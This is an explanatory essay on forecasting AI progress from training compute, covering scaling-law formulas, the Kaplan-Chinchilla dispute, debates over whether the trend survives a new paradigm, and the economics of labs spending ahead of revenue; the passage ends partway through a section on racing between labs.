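# Forecasting AI progress from computing power: the assumed technology and labs' incentives to invest

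## What a forecast based on computing power assumes

Compute-based forecasting means predicting progress in artificial intelligence (AI) from the amount of computing power that developers use for training. The usual measure is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Forecasters favor it because it is one of the few inputs to AI that anyone can count, and because language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have improved in a regular way as it has grown. A typical forecast assumes that companies will keep buying more compute and that models will keep getting better as compute grows. The end point is often general AI, meaning AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled people.

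The reasoning has five links:

1. Money buys chips, along with the data centers and electricity to run them.
2. Chips supply training compute.
3. More training compute lowers a model's loss, a measure of its error in predicting text.
4. Lower loss brings capabilities, such as writing working software.
5. Capabilities keep growing until they amount to general AI.

The investment assumption, which enters at the first link, is that companies and their financiers will keep spending, perhaps before revenue justifies it. The technology assumption applies from the third link onward. Researchers measured the relation between compute and loss on particular architectures (neural network designs, today mostly the transformer) and training methods. A forecast assumes that the same relation will hold for whatever labs use in five or ten years.

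The second link depends on efficiency. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (Lu, 2026) distinguishes the compute in a scaling formula from the physical resources that supply it. The energy a training run needs equals its compute divided by an efficiency term, which covers chips, number formats, software and system design. If efficiency doubles, the same electricity supplies twice the compute. Forecasting compute from spending therefore also requires an assumption about efficiency.

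### The formula

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the average of the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, a loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of about one in seven. A scaling law is a fitted formula for how this number falls as compute, data or model size grows. Its most compact form is

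L(C) = E + K·C^(−κ)

Here L is the loss, C is training compute, K is a positive constant that depends on the units and the training setup, and κ (kappa) is the scaling exponent. E is the irreducible loss, which no amount of compute removes because text is not fully predictable. For example, the best any model can do with the first token of a document is to predict it from how common each token is (Pearce and Song, 2024, *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*). The remainder, K·C^(−κ), is the reducible loss.

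Increasing compute tenfold multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−κ), a cut of about 11% if κ is 0.05 and about 21% if κ is 0.10. Halving the reducible loss takes 2^(1/κ) times the compute, which is about a million times if κ is 0.05 and about a thousand times if κ is 0.10. Mistaking one of these values for the other would therefore make an estimate of the compute needed wrong by a factor of about a thousand.

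The formula comes from a longer one, L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), D is the number of training tokens, and A, B, α and β are fitted constants. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to correct the network, so C ≈ 6ND. For each compute budget, one split between a bigger model and more text gives the lowest loss. Substituting that split into the longer formula gives the short one, with κ = αβ/(α+β).

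### Kaplan and Chinchilla

Two studies made these formulas famous, but they disagreed about how to split compute between model size and training text. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained transformers with as few as 768 and as many as 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens. Loss followed a power law across eight orders of magnitude of compute, with an exponent of 0.050. They fitted the whole loss, without a term for E, so their exponent is not the κ defined above. They recommended using extra compute mainly to make models larger. With ten times the compute, the model would be about 5.5 times larger but trained on only 1.8 times as much text. OpenAI's GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) and DeepMind's Gopher (280 billion) both fit that advice, with about 300 billion training tokens each.

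Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They concluded that model size and the amount of training data should grow in equal proportion, each by about 3.2 times for ten times the compute. To test this, they trained Chinchilla on 1.4 trillion tokens with the same compute budget as Gopher, a model four times its size. Chinchilla answered 67.6% of the questions correctly on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, compared with Gopher's 60.0%.

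Hoffmann and colleagues attributed part of the disagreement to the learning-rate schedule, which makes training steps smaller over time. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) tested this with over 900 training runs in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* and found that the schedule did not explain it. They first reproduced Kaplan's result, with optimal model size growing as compute to the power 0.84 on one dataset. Including the computation done by the network's last layer lowered the power to 0.71, and shortening the warm-up phase, which was too long for small models, lowered it to 0.60. Tuning the optimizer separately for each model size then brought it to 0.50, Chinchilla's value, without any learning-rate decay. Pearce and Song reached a compatible answer mostly by algebra. They pointed out that Kaplan and colleagues had left out the parameters that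 encode the vocabulary, which are a large share of a small model and a negligible share of a big one.

So an accounting choice at small scale steered the largest training budgets in the field for about two years. Loss kept falling with compute, as forecast, but the recipe for making the best use of that compute was wrong, and nothing in the small-scale fit had shown the error. Small-scale fits can still mislead. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted scaling laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and varied how many combinations of training settings they tried at each size. They could see no law with 4 combinations and got an accurate one only with 256.

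Pearce and Song also reconciled the exponents. When the formula includes E, the Chinchilla data give a κ of 0.155 to 0.178, well above both values in the worked example. Ten times the compute then cuts reducible loss by 30 to 34%, and halving that loss takes about 50 to 90 times the compute.

How much reducible loss remains is less certain, because E is an estimate. Hoffmann and colleagues put it at 1.69 and took it to be the entropy of natural text. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published figure, found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early, and estimated E at 1.82. For Chinchilla's own size and data, the first fit gives a reducible loss of about 0.23 and the second about 0.16, out of a total just under 2. On the second fit, ten times the compute would lower the total loss by less than 3%.

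Nobody has a settled explanation of why the curve has this shape. Kaplan and colleagues said they had no solid theory for any of their laws, and *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) still describes the reason for the power law as unclear. Confidence in the extrapolation rests on the curve's long record, which cannot show where the pattern stops. The Chinchilla optimum is about 20 tokens per parameter, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that developers deliberately train some models on far more text than that to get a small model that is cheap to run. The formula gives the lowest loss achievable with a given amount of computing power, which may differ from the loss of the model a lab sells.

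### Loss is not capability

Loss is an average over a large body of text, most of which has nothing to do with skills such as finding a bug or checking a proof. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) points out that this average weights every token equally, though some tokens are more informative than others about a given skill. It also found that models trained with the same compute scored differently on some benchmarks (standard tests for models). Kaplan and colleagues had already warned that a smooth decline in loss might hide abrupt changes in what models can do.

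To predict test scores from loss, forecasters usually fit an S-shaped curve that rises from chance level to a ceiling. According to *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), this assumes that average loss is enough to predict the score on every task and that the S-shape is right. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found steady, predictable improvement on 18 (39%). On the other 28, performance fell as models improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, was noisy, or showed no trend. Changing the text used to measure loss could even reverse which of two training datasets looked better.

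That is a serious problem for anyone forecasting a particular skill, though the 39% figure comes from existing experiments and may not hold in others. Some of the irregularity was an artifact. One reading-comprehension test showed no clear trend in a set of models with similar losses, but a trend appeared in another set with a wider range of losses.

More encouragingly, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2025) found that models with equal loss have equal capabilities, even if they differ in size or architecture, provided that they learned from the same data. Lourie and colleagues build their 2026 method on this work. The result is very useful for research on a fixed dataset, but less useful for a forecast across several generations of models, because labs change their data from one generation to the next and much of the later training does not consist of predicting text.

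### Joining compute to capability directly

Another approach leaves loss out. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organization Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it. Single benchmarks are poor rulers for long trends, because models go from failing nearly everything to passing nearly everything within a few years or less. The method gives each model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, and assumes that

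score = σ(slope × (ability − difficulty))

where σ is an S-shaped function running from 0 to 100%. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Because many models have taken several of the same tests, the fit can compare two models that never took the same one. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. GPT-4, from March 2023, came out at 1.60 and GPT-5, from 2025, at 2.65. (The public index rescales these numbers.)

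That fit does not use compute, so comparing its ability scores with compute is informative. Within three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with a single recipe, ability rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute. On average, a tenfold increase in compute raised ability by about 0.39 points. At that rate, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 would have taken about 500 times the compute if methods had not improved. This estimate varies widely by family, from about 190 times for the one with the steepest slope to about 6,000 times for the one with the flattest.

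Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single score has limits. Anthropic's Claude models did better than the fit predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images. The benchmarks lean toward mathematics and reasoning, and many lack realism. The main gap in the last link of the chain is that no point on the scale marks general AI. They say it is unclear exactly what a score of 3 would mean. They suggest comparing it with earlier jumps between models or with the length of tasks that models can complete, but call the latter comparison fairly speculative too.

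### Compute-equivalent gain and effective compute

AI methods improve, so forecasters need a way to account for that improvement along with the growth in compute. The compute-equivalent gain of a better method is the factor by which it reduces the compute needed to reach the same performance. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by that gain, which is always measured relative to a stated reference method.

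Suppose that last year's method needed 6×10^24 FLOP to reach a certain score, and this year's needs 1×10^24. The compute-equivalent gain is 6. If a lab now trains a model with 3×10^24 FLOP using the new method, its effective compute is 18×10^24 FLOP, because last year's method would have needed that much to do as well. The lab has halved its physical compute and tripled its effective compute. (This is separate from the efficiency that Lu describes. A more efficient chip supplies more operations per unit of energy; a better training method gets more out of each operation.)

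The factor of 6 is Ho and colleagues' central estimate of how much the compute needed for a given capability falls each year, but their range runs from 1 to 50. If the factor is 1, better methods contribute nothing and progress depends entirely on buying more compute. If it is 50, methods matter far more than chips, and a slowdown in spending would slow progress much less.

In the formula, a constant gain g replaces C with gC, which moves the curve without changing its exponent κ. If a new method also changes κ, the gain depends on the amount of compute used, so a single number can't describe it. Ho and colleagues assumed a constant gain because they lacked the data to test anything else.

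### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Arguments about whether "scaling is over" often mix three claims that need different evidence.

One assumption is that the scaling law holds, meaning that loss still depends on compute as earlier fits predicted. Only a large, well-tuned training run with enough data could refute this, by producing a loss clearly off the curve. A canceled data center has no bearing on it, and neither does a disappointing product, because loss and usefulness are only loosely connected.

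A separate claim, which includes the assumption about investment, is that labs can still exploit the law because the money, chips, electricity and text for the next step are available. Text is a real constraint. Hoffmann and colleagues estimate that a compute-optimal model with 1 trillion parameters needs about 1.3×10^26 FLOP and 21 trillion tokens. One with 10 trillion parameters needs a hundred times the compute and ten times the text, 216 trillion tokens. Even if the law held at that scale, a lab that could not pay for the chips or find the text could not use it.

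The boldest claim is that following the law leads to general AI. Lu describes the scaling law as a ratio law. It relates changes in loss to changes in compute, and does not guarantee any level of capability at any budget. Even if labs paid for every chip and loss fell on schedule, the resulting models could still be unable to do some part of skilled work, such as learning a new job over months. General AI could also arrive through a technology to which the measured law never applied, in which case a forecast could get the date roughly right using the wrong curve.

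## Three views on whether the trend survives a change of technology

Commentators disagree about whether the compute trend would still help predict when general AI will arrive if it needs a different technology, which most of them call a new paradigm. The blogger Scott Alexander thinks it would, because he expects a successor to continue roughly from where the present technology stops. The AI researcher Yann LeCun and several other prominent critics think the trend applies only to large language models (LLMs), which they believe lack something that more compute will not supply. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who draws on neuroscience, agrees with them about LLMs but expects the right technology to need so little compute that forecasters are tracking the wrong quantity.

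### The trend carries over

Alexander (2026), in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, argues that even if LLMs can never be general AI, it doesn't follow that general AI is too far off to worry about, as skeptics often conclude. He lists the landmarks on the way to modern LLMs: neural networks in the 1950s, the multi-layer perceptron (a network with several layers) in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022 and step-by-step reasoning in 2024. A future general AI would build on some of the same advances. He expects it to be a neural network, since the brain is one, and probably to use deep learning. Skeptics usually think the field went wrong at the transformer, which is fairly recent.

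Alexander argues that new paradigms have allowed scaling to continue after old ones stopped turning compute into results efficiently. In his view, labs have no reason to risk a rival method while LLMs still improve with scale. If LLMs stall, he expects "a few months of confusion" while labs try proposals they already have, and then growth at the old rate from wherever LLMs stopped. Existing data centers would shorten the delay. Developers spent most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT scaling up, but a successor could use today's compute immediately.

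In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026), Alexander cites aviation as a precedent. He describes how the airspeed record climbed through three or four generations of engine, each of which improved, reached its limits and gave way to a better one. The climb ended when ramjets topped out at about 3,500 km/h and there wasn't the economic or regulatory will to develop anything faster. New kinds of engine kept arriving only as long as somebody would pay for them, so the argument that a new technology will continue the trend depends on the assumption that investment will continue. A stall in LLMs would make investors hesitate, and a few months of confusion could become much longer if they withdrew their money.

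Existing hardware may also be poorly suited to a new technology. Labs bought their chips and wrote their software for the large matrix multiplications that transformers rely on. A technology with a different pattern of computation would start with a low value of the efficiency term that Lu describes, so the same data centers would supply less usable compute until engineers adapted. Alexander could fairly reply that labs will prefer a successor that runs well on the hardware they own, but that successor may not be the one that leads to general AI.

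### The Lindy estimate

Alexander estimates the wait for a successor using Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that a process nobody understands should be expected to last about as long again as it already has. For example, if a sign beside a geyser shows that it last erupted ten minutes ago, an eruption within the hour is likely, but not if the sign shows that the last eruption was 100,000 years ago.

The arithmetic is short. Let a be the present age of a method and T the unknown total time until something equally important replaces it. If today is a random moment in that period, the fraction already past, a/T, is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The replacement comes within t years if that fraction is greater than a/(a+t), so

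P(replacement within t years) = t/(a + t)

The transformer is nine years old, and Alexander puts the chance of an equally big advance at 25% (3/12) within three years and 50% (9/18) within nine. The formula divides the number of years ahead by that number plus the technology's current age. For deep learning, which is 16 years old, it gives a 25% chance within a little over five years and a 50% chance within 16.

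It also gives figures that Alexander doesn't mention. For the transformer, the chance of a new paradigm reaches 75% within 27 years, and the central 90% range runs from about six months to 171 years. The average wait is infinite because very long waits remain too likely. An estimate this loose is enough to rebut the claim that a new paradigm must be far away, which is all Alexander needs from it, but it is nearly useless for predicting when one will arrive.

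The choice of reference class matters even more. *Bathing Machines and the Lindy Effect*, an essay on whether the rule predicts anything, raises the obvious difficulty of defining the thing whose age one is counting. Alexander's own list offers several candidates:

| Last comparable advance | Age in 2026 | 25% chance within | 50% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning (2024) | 2 years | 8 months | 2 years |
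| Transformer (2017) | 9 years | 3 years | 9 years |
| Deep learning (2010) | 16 years | 5 years | 16 years |
| Multi-layer perceptron (1967) | 59 years | 20 years | 59 years |

Someone who thinks general AI needs only another step like the last one will use the top row, while someone who thinks the field took a wrong turn in 1967 will use the bottom row. The formula doesn't settle which view is right, so their original disagreement remains.

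The same list allows a crude test of the rule. In 1976 the multi-layer perceptron was nine years old, as the transformer is now, and the rule would have given a 25% chance of a comparable advance by 1979. The next one, deep learning, came in 2010. The rule would have given a 21% chance of waiting at least that long, so the delay is only weak evidence against it. In 2009 the rule would have put the chance of a breakthrough within a year at about 2%, and deep learning arrived the next year. A handful of gaps between advances, picked out in hindsight, can't show whether the rule is well calibrated.

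The Lindy effect is also a rule for when we know only how long something has lasted, and we know more than that about AI research. skybrian, in *The Lindy Effect*, summarizes a paper that recommends thinking about hazard rates, meaning the chance that a thing ends in the next moment given that it has lasted so far. A radioactive atom has a constant hazard rate, so its age doesn't affect its chance of decaying. An observer who doesn't know the half-life will still see a Lindy effect, because long survival suggests a long half-life. With AI, we can see some of what drives the hazard rate. Alexander points out that the number of researchers has grown at an unprecedented pace and that AI will soon add to it, so he treats the Lindy figure as an upper bound on the wait. But he also thinks labs won't pursue alternatives while LLMs keep improving, which would lower the hazard rate for now, and he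 doesn't weigh the two effects against each other.

Finally, the calculation estimates when the next advance as big as the transformer will arrive, but that may not be the advance general AI requires. If general AI takes two such advances, the rule can't estimate when the second will come, because the wait for it begins only when the first arrives.

### Sutton's Bitter Lesson

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial, error and reward, gave an older reason to trust compute over any particular method. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that make use of computation win in the end, "and by a large margin". In 1997 a chess program used massive search to beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, which dismayed researchers who had tried to build in human understanding of the game. Search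 and self-play had similar success in Go 20 years later. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat systems that contained knowledge of words and the human vocal tract, and deep learning later relied even less on such knowledge. Computer vision researchers abandoned hand-designed edge and shape detectors. Sutton's explanation is that computation keeps getting cheaper, so a method that can use more of it eventually overtakes one that can't.

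This history supports the idea that compute stays useful when methods change, but it doesn't show how fast progress will be after the change. A forecaster needs that rate to extend a trend line through a change of technology. Sutton fitted no curves, and his cases moved at very different speeds. Go was two decades behind chess, and natural language processing changed gradually over decades.

Sutton also does not think LLMs are clearly the kind of method his bitter lesson favors. In the interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that LLMs use massive computation but are also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". An LLM learns what a person would say in a given situation, but does not learn by acting, seeing what happens and correcting itself. Sutton expects systems that do learn from their own experience to overtake LLMs, which would make LLMs another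 example of the bitter lesson.

Patel asked why developers couldn't start from an LLM and add experience, and pointed to models that had won gold at the International Math Olympiad. Sutton answered that mathematics is more like planning with known rules, whereas the empirical world has to be learned. He said that nothing in principle rules out starting from human knowledge, but that in practice it has always turned out badly. He speculated that this is because people get locked into it. Alexander can therefore cite Sutton to support the long-run value of compute, but not to support a smooth transition from LLMs to whatever follows.

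### General AI needs another technology

LeCun has put the most money behind the claim that LLMs are the wrong technology. He spent about 12 years as Meta's chief AI scientist, left in late 2025, and now has $1.03 billion for his company AMI Labs (Tech Times, *Yann LeCun World Models Bet*, 2026). He thinks LLMs lack a world model, a system that has learned how the physical world behaves and can predict the result of an action before taking it. In Paris in July, he argued that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online (Dina, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, 2026).

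According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), Yann LeCun granted in an October talk in Seoul that LLMs excel at programming and mathematics, where sequences are predictable, but said that most information about the real world is much harder to predict. He pointed out that nobody has built a robot that can do a task without training for it, or a car that drives itself everywhere, though any teenager can learn to drive with a few hours' practice.

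Those gaps are real, but LeCun has a poor record of predicting what models can't learn from text. In January 2022 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that no model trained on text, not even a "GPT-5000", would learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Chatbots were answering such questions correctly little more than a year later. His own approach is also unproven. Tech Times reports that preprints from his circle in May 2026 supported the training target that AMI's models use, but showed that current models of this kind remain brittle. Even if LeCun is right about driving and housework, a forecast of general AI could still come true on time, because neither is intellectual work. His case also requires that planning a business or running a laboratory depend on the same missing understanding.

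François Chollet thinks the missing ability is learning a new skill from very few examples. He designed the ARC-AGI tests, which pose small visual puzzles that a model can't have memorized, and he favors combining neural networks with a search over short programs. In 2024 he complained that OpenAI had "set back progress to AGI [artificial general intelligence] by five to 10 years", a remark repeated in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026). Six months after the original remark, OpenAI's o3, an LLM trained to reason at length, scored about 76% on the first version of ARC-AGI, where earlier LLMs had done badly. Chollet acknowledged a genuine advance, and his organization has since moved on to harder versions.

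Some evidence supports his preferred mixture. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes a solver with no neural network. It searches for the short program that best compresses each puzzle's examples. It solved 13.33% of the public tasks in ARC-AGI-2 for $0.000035 per task. Case and Danger put this on par with the top contest scores of 2025, at less than a five-thousandth of the cost. Combined with the previous year's winning neural entry, the solver reached 31.53% on the contest leaderboard, which they take as a sign that the two approaches work better together than apart. The comparison with the 2025 scores is loose, because those scores came from private tasks, and the contest's hardware limits exclude the largest commercial models, which score far higher. One family of puzzles is also very different from general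 work, and Case and Danger do not want the field to return to purely symbolic AI.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, also wants to combine deep learning with something else, and his main criticism of LLMs is that they are unreliable. *The great Generative AI unraveling* (Marcus, 2026) now focuses mostly on money. Marcus predicted in 2023 that labs using similar methods and similar data would end up in a price war and that OpenAI would lose its lead, and he counts lower prices and stiffer competition as vindication. But a price war can break out over a technology that works very well, so this is weak evidence about what LLMs can become. On reliability, he concedes that there is an argument that things are improving, but perhaps not fast enough to justify the trillions being invested. This claim about pace and cost is much narrower than the claim that LLMs can't become reliable.

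Of the four critics, Ilya Sutskever is the hardest to dismiss as an outsider, because he co-founded OpenAI and helped start the scaling era. In a November 2025 interview with Patel, he said that models generalize far worse than people do, and that the field was leaving an age of scaling and returning to an age of research, now with much bigger computers. He guessed that a system that learns as well as a human was 5 to 20 years away, and it is too early to test that range.

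"Today's technology" keeps changing, which counts against all four. Labs have added reasoning, tools and reinforcement learning to the text predictor of 2020, and each addition has removed items from the critics' lists of shortcomings. Sutton replies that LLMs still don't learn on the job, and Patel makes the same point in his own best statement of Sutton's case. When something unexpected happens, the model doesn't change. Patel countered that models do adapt within a single problem, for example by noticing that an approach is failing and starting again. Much of the dispute is about whether that kind of adaptation, extended over months of work, can substitute for lasting learning.

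Even if the critics are right about LLMs, general AI could still be close. Sutskever's range begins in 2030, near the dates given by many forecasts based on scaling LLMs. But if the critics are right, scaling LLMs is not a reason to expect general AI around then. If the timing depends on a discovery, another tenfold increase in compute would bring general AI closer only by letting researchers run more experiments.

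### General AI could need far less compute

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) argues that a fairly simple, undiscovered learning algorithm lies at the core of intelligence. He cites the human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, as an existence proof. The cortex consists of about 100 million repeating units. On his account, it starts with random settings and acquires almost all its knowledge by learning. Its design has to fit in the genome and changed little after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees, yet it enabled humans to invent farming, science and computers.

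He guesses that human-level AI running at human speed would need about as much computing power as one gaming GPU (a graphics chip), even to train from scratch. He also puts the training compute at a thousandth of what LLMs used in 2022. He takes GPT-4's 2×10^25 FLOP as the reference, so the figure would be about 2×10^22 FLOP. Ten data-center GPUs, each doing 10^15 operations per second, could do that much computation in 23 days. He bases the guess on his views about what the brain computes. In an earlier essay, *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, he treats the brain's computation as an upper bound on what such an AI would need, and notes that a forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was orders of magnitude higher than his.

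People often support this view with the brain's energy use. A brain runs on about 20 watts, or 3.5 megawatt-hours over 20 years. GPT-4's training compute, on chips of its generation, would take at least 20 gigawatt-hours, several thousand times as much. But Byrnes's view requires the algorithm itself to use fewer operations, and the energy comparison can't establish that. Neurons may simply spend less energy on each operation than chips do, in which case the brain is evidence only that better hardware is possible.

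The amount of data people learn from is better evidence, though it depends on what one counts. A child hears something like 100 million words by the early teens, while Chinchilla trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, more than ten thousand times as many. This suggests that language can be learned from far less data. LeCun, however, argues that a child has taken in more data than a chatbot once sight is included. If people learn language quickly because years of seeing and handling things have prepared them for it, an artificial learner may need that experience too, and processing video takes a lot of compute.

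A thousandfold saving in computing power is not unusual in itself, since Ho and colleagues' central estimate of a sixfold gain per year compounds to that in just under four years. At that rate, matching the original GPT-4 should now take about 2×10^22 FLOP. Byrnes makes a much stronger claim, that the same amount would be enough for an AI that could found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue with no human help.

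The usual objection is that somebody would have found such an algorithm already. Byrnes replies that simple ideas can stay hidden for a long time, and gives as examples wheels on suitcases and the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem that had gone unsolved despite a million-dollar prize. A proof found with AI settled it in November 2026. His point about hidden ideas still stands, but the proof weakens his claim that LLMs get their power almost entirely from imitating human text and are therefore naturally limited to existing human knowledge. In mathematics, at least, where a computer can check the answer, AI has gone beyond that limit.

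A long comment under Byrnes's essay raises a more damaging objection. The commenter argues that an inefficient version of a new technology will come before the efficient one, and that it will first become useful on a huge cluster, probably in combination with LLMs. On this view, more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU, a much bigger machine will already be automating large parts of AI research. The commenter also doubts that a simple core means quick progress, because modern LLMs took many years to develop even though a 30-page guide could convey their core.

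The commenter estimates that each tenfold increase in compute improved AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught game-playing program, by 2 to 4 standard deviations of human playing strength. At that rate, going from a skilled player to far beyond the best would take 30 to 300 times the compute. For AI in general, the commenter expects only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase around the level of top humans. If that rate held throughout, covering the same range would take nearly 40,000 times the compute. Starting from Byrnes's 2×10^22 FLOP, strongly superhuman AI would then need about 8×10^26 FLOP, which is well above GPT-4's training compute and would again require giant data centers.

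Byrnes answers that a slow transition needs a bottleneck that lets the new technology do impressive work but keeps it short of superintelligence for years, and he can't see what that would be. The commenter suggests efficiency, because an early version might need a thousand times the compute of a human lifetime, and reducing that would take a lot of research. This slower course seems more likely, since most technologies, including LLMs, have developed that way. It would also restore some of the compute forecast's value, because whoever had the largest clusters would get there first.

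If Byrnes is right, the necessary hardware has been on sale for years and only the idea is missing, so general AI could arrive earlier than a compute forecast predicts. In June 2025 he guessed that it was "probably 5 to 25 years" away, which is no earlier than many forecasts based on LLMs. The more practical difference is that a collapse in AI spending would offer little protection against general AI arriving suddenly.

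### Observations that would separate the views

LeCun already grants that LLMs are good at mathematics, so more theorems proved by LLMs will not settle much between him and Alexander. A better test would be whether an LLM can learn on the job and retain what it learns. If an LLM with some additional training could start a job knowing little about it and match an experienced employee some months later, without its developer retraining it, the critics and Byrnes would be wrong about what LLMs lack, and Alexander's question about a successor to LLMs would hardly matter.

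Alexander expects that if progress stalls, it will resume at its old rate after a pause of months. Several years without progress, while labs still had plenty of compute and money, would be strong evidence against his view. If the money ran out at the same time, nobody could tell whether the technology or the lack of investment had caused the stall.

The best test of these views would be the training compute of the first system outside the LLM line to do valuable intellectual work that LLMs can't. Compute close to that of the largest training runs of its day would support Alexander and the commenter, while a figure a thousand times smaller would support Byrnes. Byrnes warns that there may be little time to measure this, because he expects the technology to go from looking irrelevant to superintelligence in at most two years. For the same reason, the absence of any such system today is only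 weak evidence against him.

Alexander's forecast of growth "at the same rate" is right only if the pace of improvement survives a change of technology. The last big change of architecture, from LSTM networks to transformers, provides one piece of evidence. Byrnes cites Kaplan and colleagues' separate curves for the two as proof that different methods relate compute to performance differently. But separate curves can have the same slope, and the slope matters more for a forecast than the gap between them.

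## Why labs spend ahead of revenue, and why critics expect them to stop

A compute forecast holds only if someone keeps paying for bigger training runs, whatever technology comes next. Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, mostly spend more than those models earn. They get the difference from investors or from hyperscalers, which are companies that own very large data centers, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet. Executives have given several reasons for spending before the revenue is clear, but critics doubt that financiers will accept those reasons for much longer.

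### Profitable models at a company that loses money

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says that labs lose money because they are scaling up. "Each model makes money, but the company loses money," he told Patel on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026. In his made-up example, a lab spends $1 billion to train a model. The next year the model brings in $4 billion and costs $1 billion to run, so it makes $2 billion over its life. In that same year, though, the lab spends $10 billion training the next model. If the same ratios hold for three generations and training costs then level off, the accounts look like this, in billions of dollars:

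| Year | Revenue | Running the current model | Training the next model | Company's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 (model A) | −1 |
| 2 | 4 (from A) | 1 | 10 (model B) | −7 |
| 3 | 40 (from B) | 10 | 100 (model C) | −70 |
| 4 | 400 (from C) | 100 | 100 (model D) | +200 |

Models A, B and C earn profits of $2 billion, $20 billion and $200 billion over their lives. The company loses $78 billion over the first three years and makes a profit in the fourth only because model D costs no more than model C. If D cost ten times as much, the company would lose $700 billion that year.

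This arithmetic is weak because it depends heavily on the newest model. When model C goes on sale, it accounts for 90% of what the lab has spent training the three models. If it sold only as well as model B, it would lose $70 billion, more than three times the combined profit from A and B. Profits from earlier models therefore give little protection to whoever finances the next one.

Losses like these are easier to defend if a company has a healthy gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of what it sells. The newsletter Understanding AI contrasts Amazon, which generally sold goods for more than it paid for them and lost money on expansion, with MoviePass, whose typical $9.95 subscriber used more than $9.95 worth of cinema tickets. Amodei is claiming that labs resemble Amazon. Unlike Amazon, however, labs have to develop a better product every few months to keep their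 customers.

In *Can AI companies become profitable?*, Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) tested the claim on GPT-5. They counted all of OpenAI's sales during the model's four months as its flagship, because the company's finances can't be separated by model. Revenue was about $6 billion and the computing cost of serving users was about $4 billion, which left a gross profit of about $2 billion. OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on research and development in the four months before the launch. GPT-5 would have needed ten months to repay that at the same rate of profit, but a Google model had arguably overtaken it within three months. The result depends on how much of the research is charged to GPT-5, and some of that work will also help its successors. Still, it suggests that Amodei's example assumes margins that are too high, and that a model's useful life matters as much as its margin.

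Amodei also described where he expects the industry to settle. A lab spends $100 billion a year on compute, uses half to serve customers who pay $150 billion, uses the other half for research, and makes a $50 billion profit. The lab has to commit to the $100 billion before it knows how much customers will want. If demand is half what it expected, revenue is $75 billion, serving takes $25 billion of compute, and the lab loses $25 billion but has $75 billion of compute for research. If demand is 50% higher than expected, the lab makes a $125 billion profit but has only $25 billion of compute left for research. So weak demand can raise training compute for a while, because the lab has already paid for the chips. Weak demand affects the trend later, when the lab places its next order.

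A commenter on the essay *AI companies are already profitable in the way that matters* shows that this steady state is incompatible with rapid growth. Suppose a lab's total compute triples each year and half of it serves customers. Next year, serving customers will take 1.5 times the lab's total compute this year. If the lab wants to put that much compute into research now, it needs more than it has. Somebody else must pay for the difference for as long as the tripling continues.

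The essay argues that AI would remain profitable even if all outside funding stopped, because labs charge more for each answer than it costs to produce. That may well be true, but chatbots could go on answering questions for years while training compute stopped growing, and a compute forecast would then fail. Dubach raises a further difficulty in *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls*: if labs stop building bigger models so that they can collect profits, open-source models will catch up and undercut them.

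### A race for a large prize

Several lab leaders say they are moving faster than they would like. In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too. He answered, "I think so," and Amodei agreed (Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin*, 2026). Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

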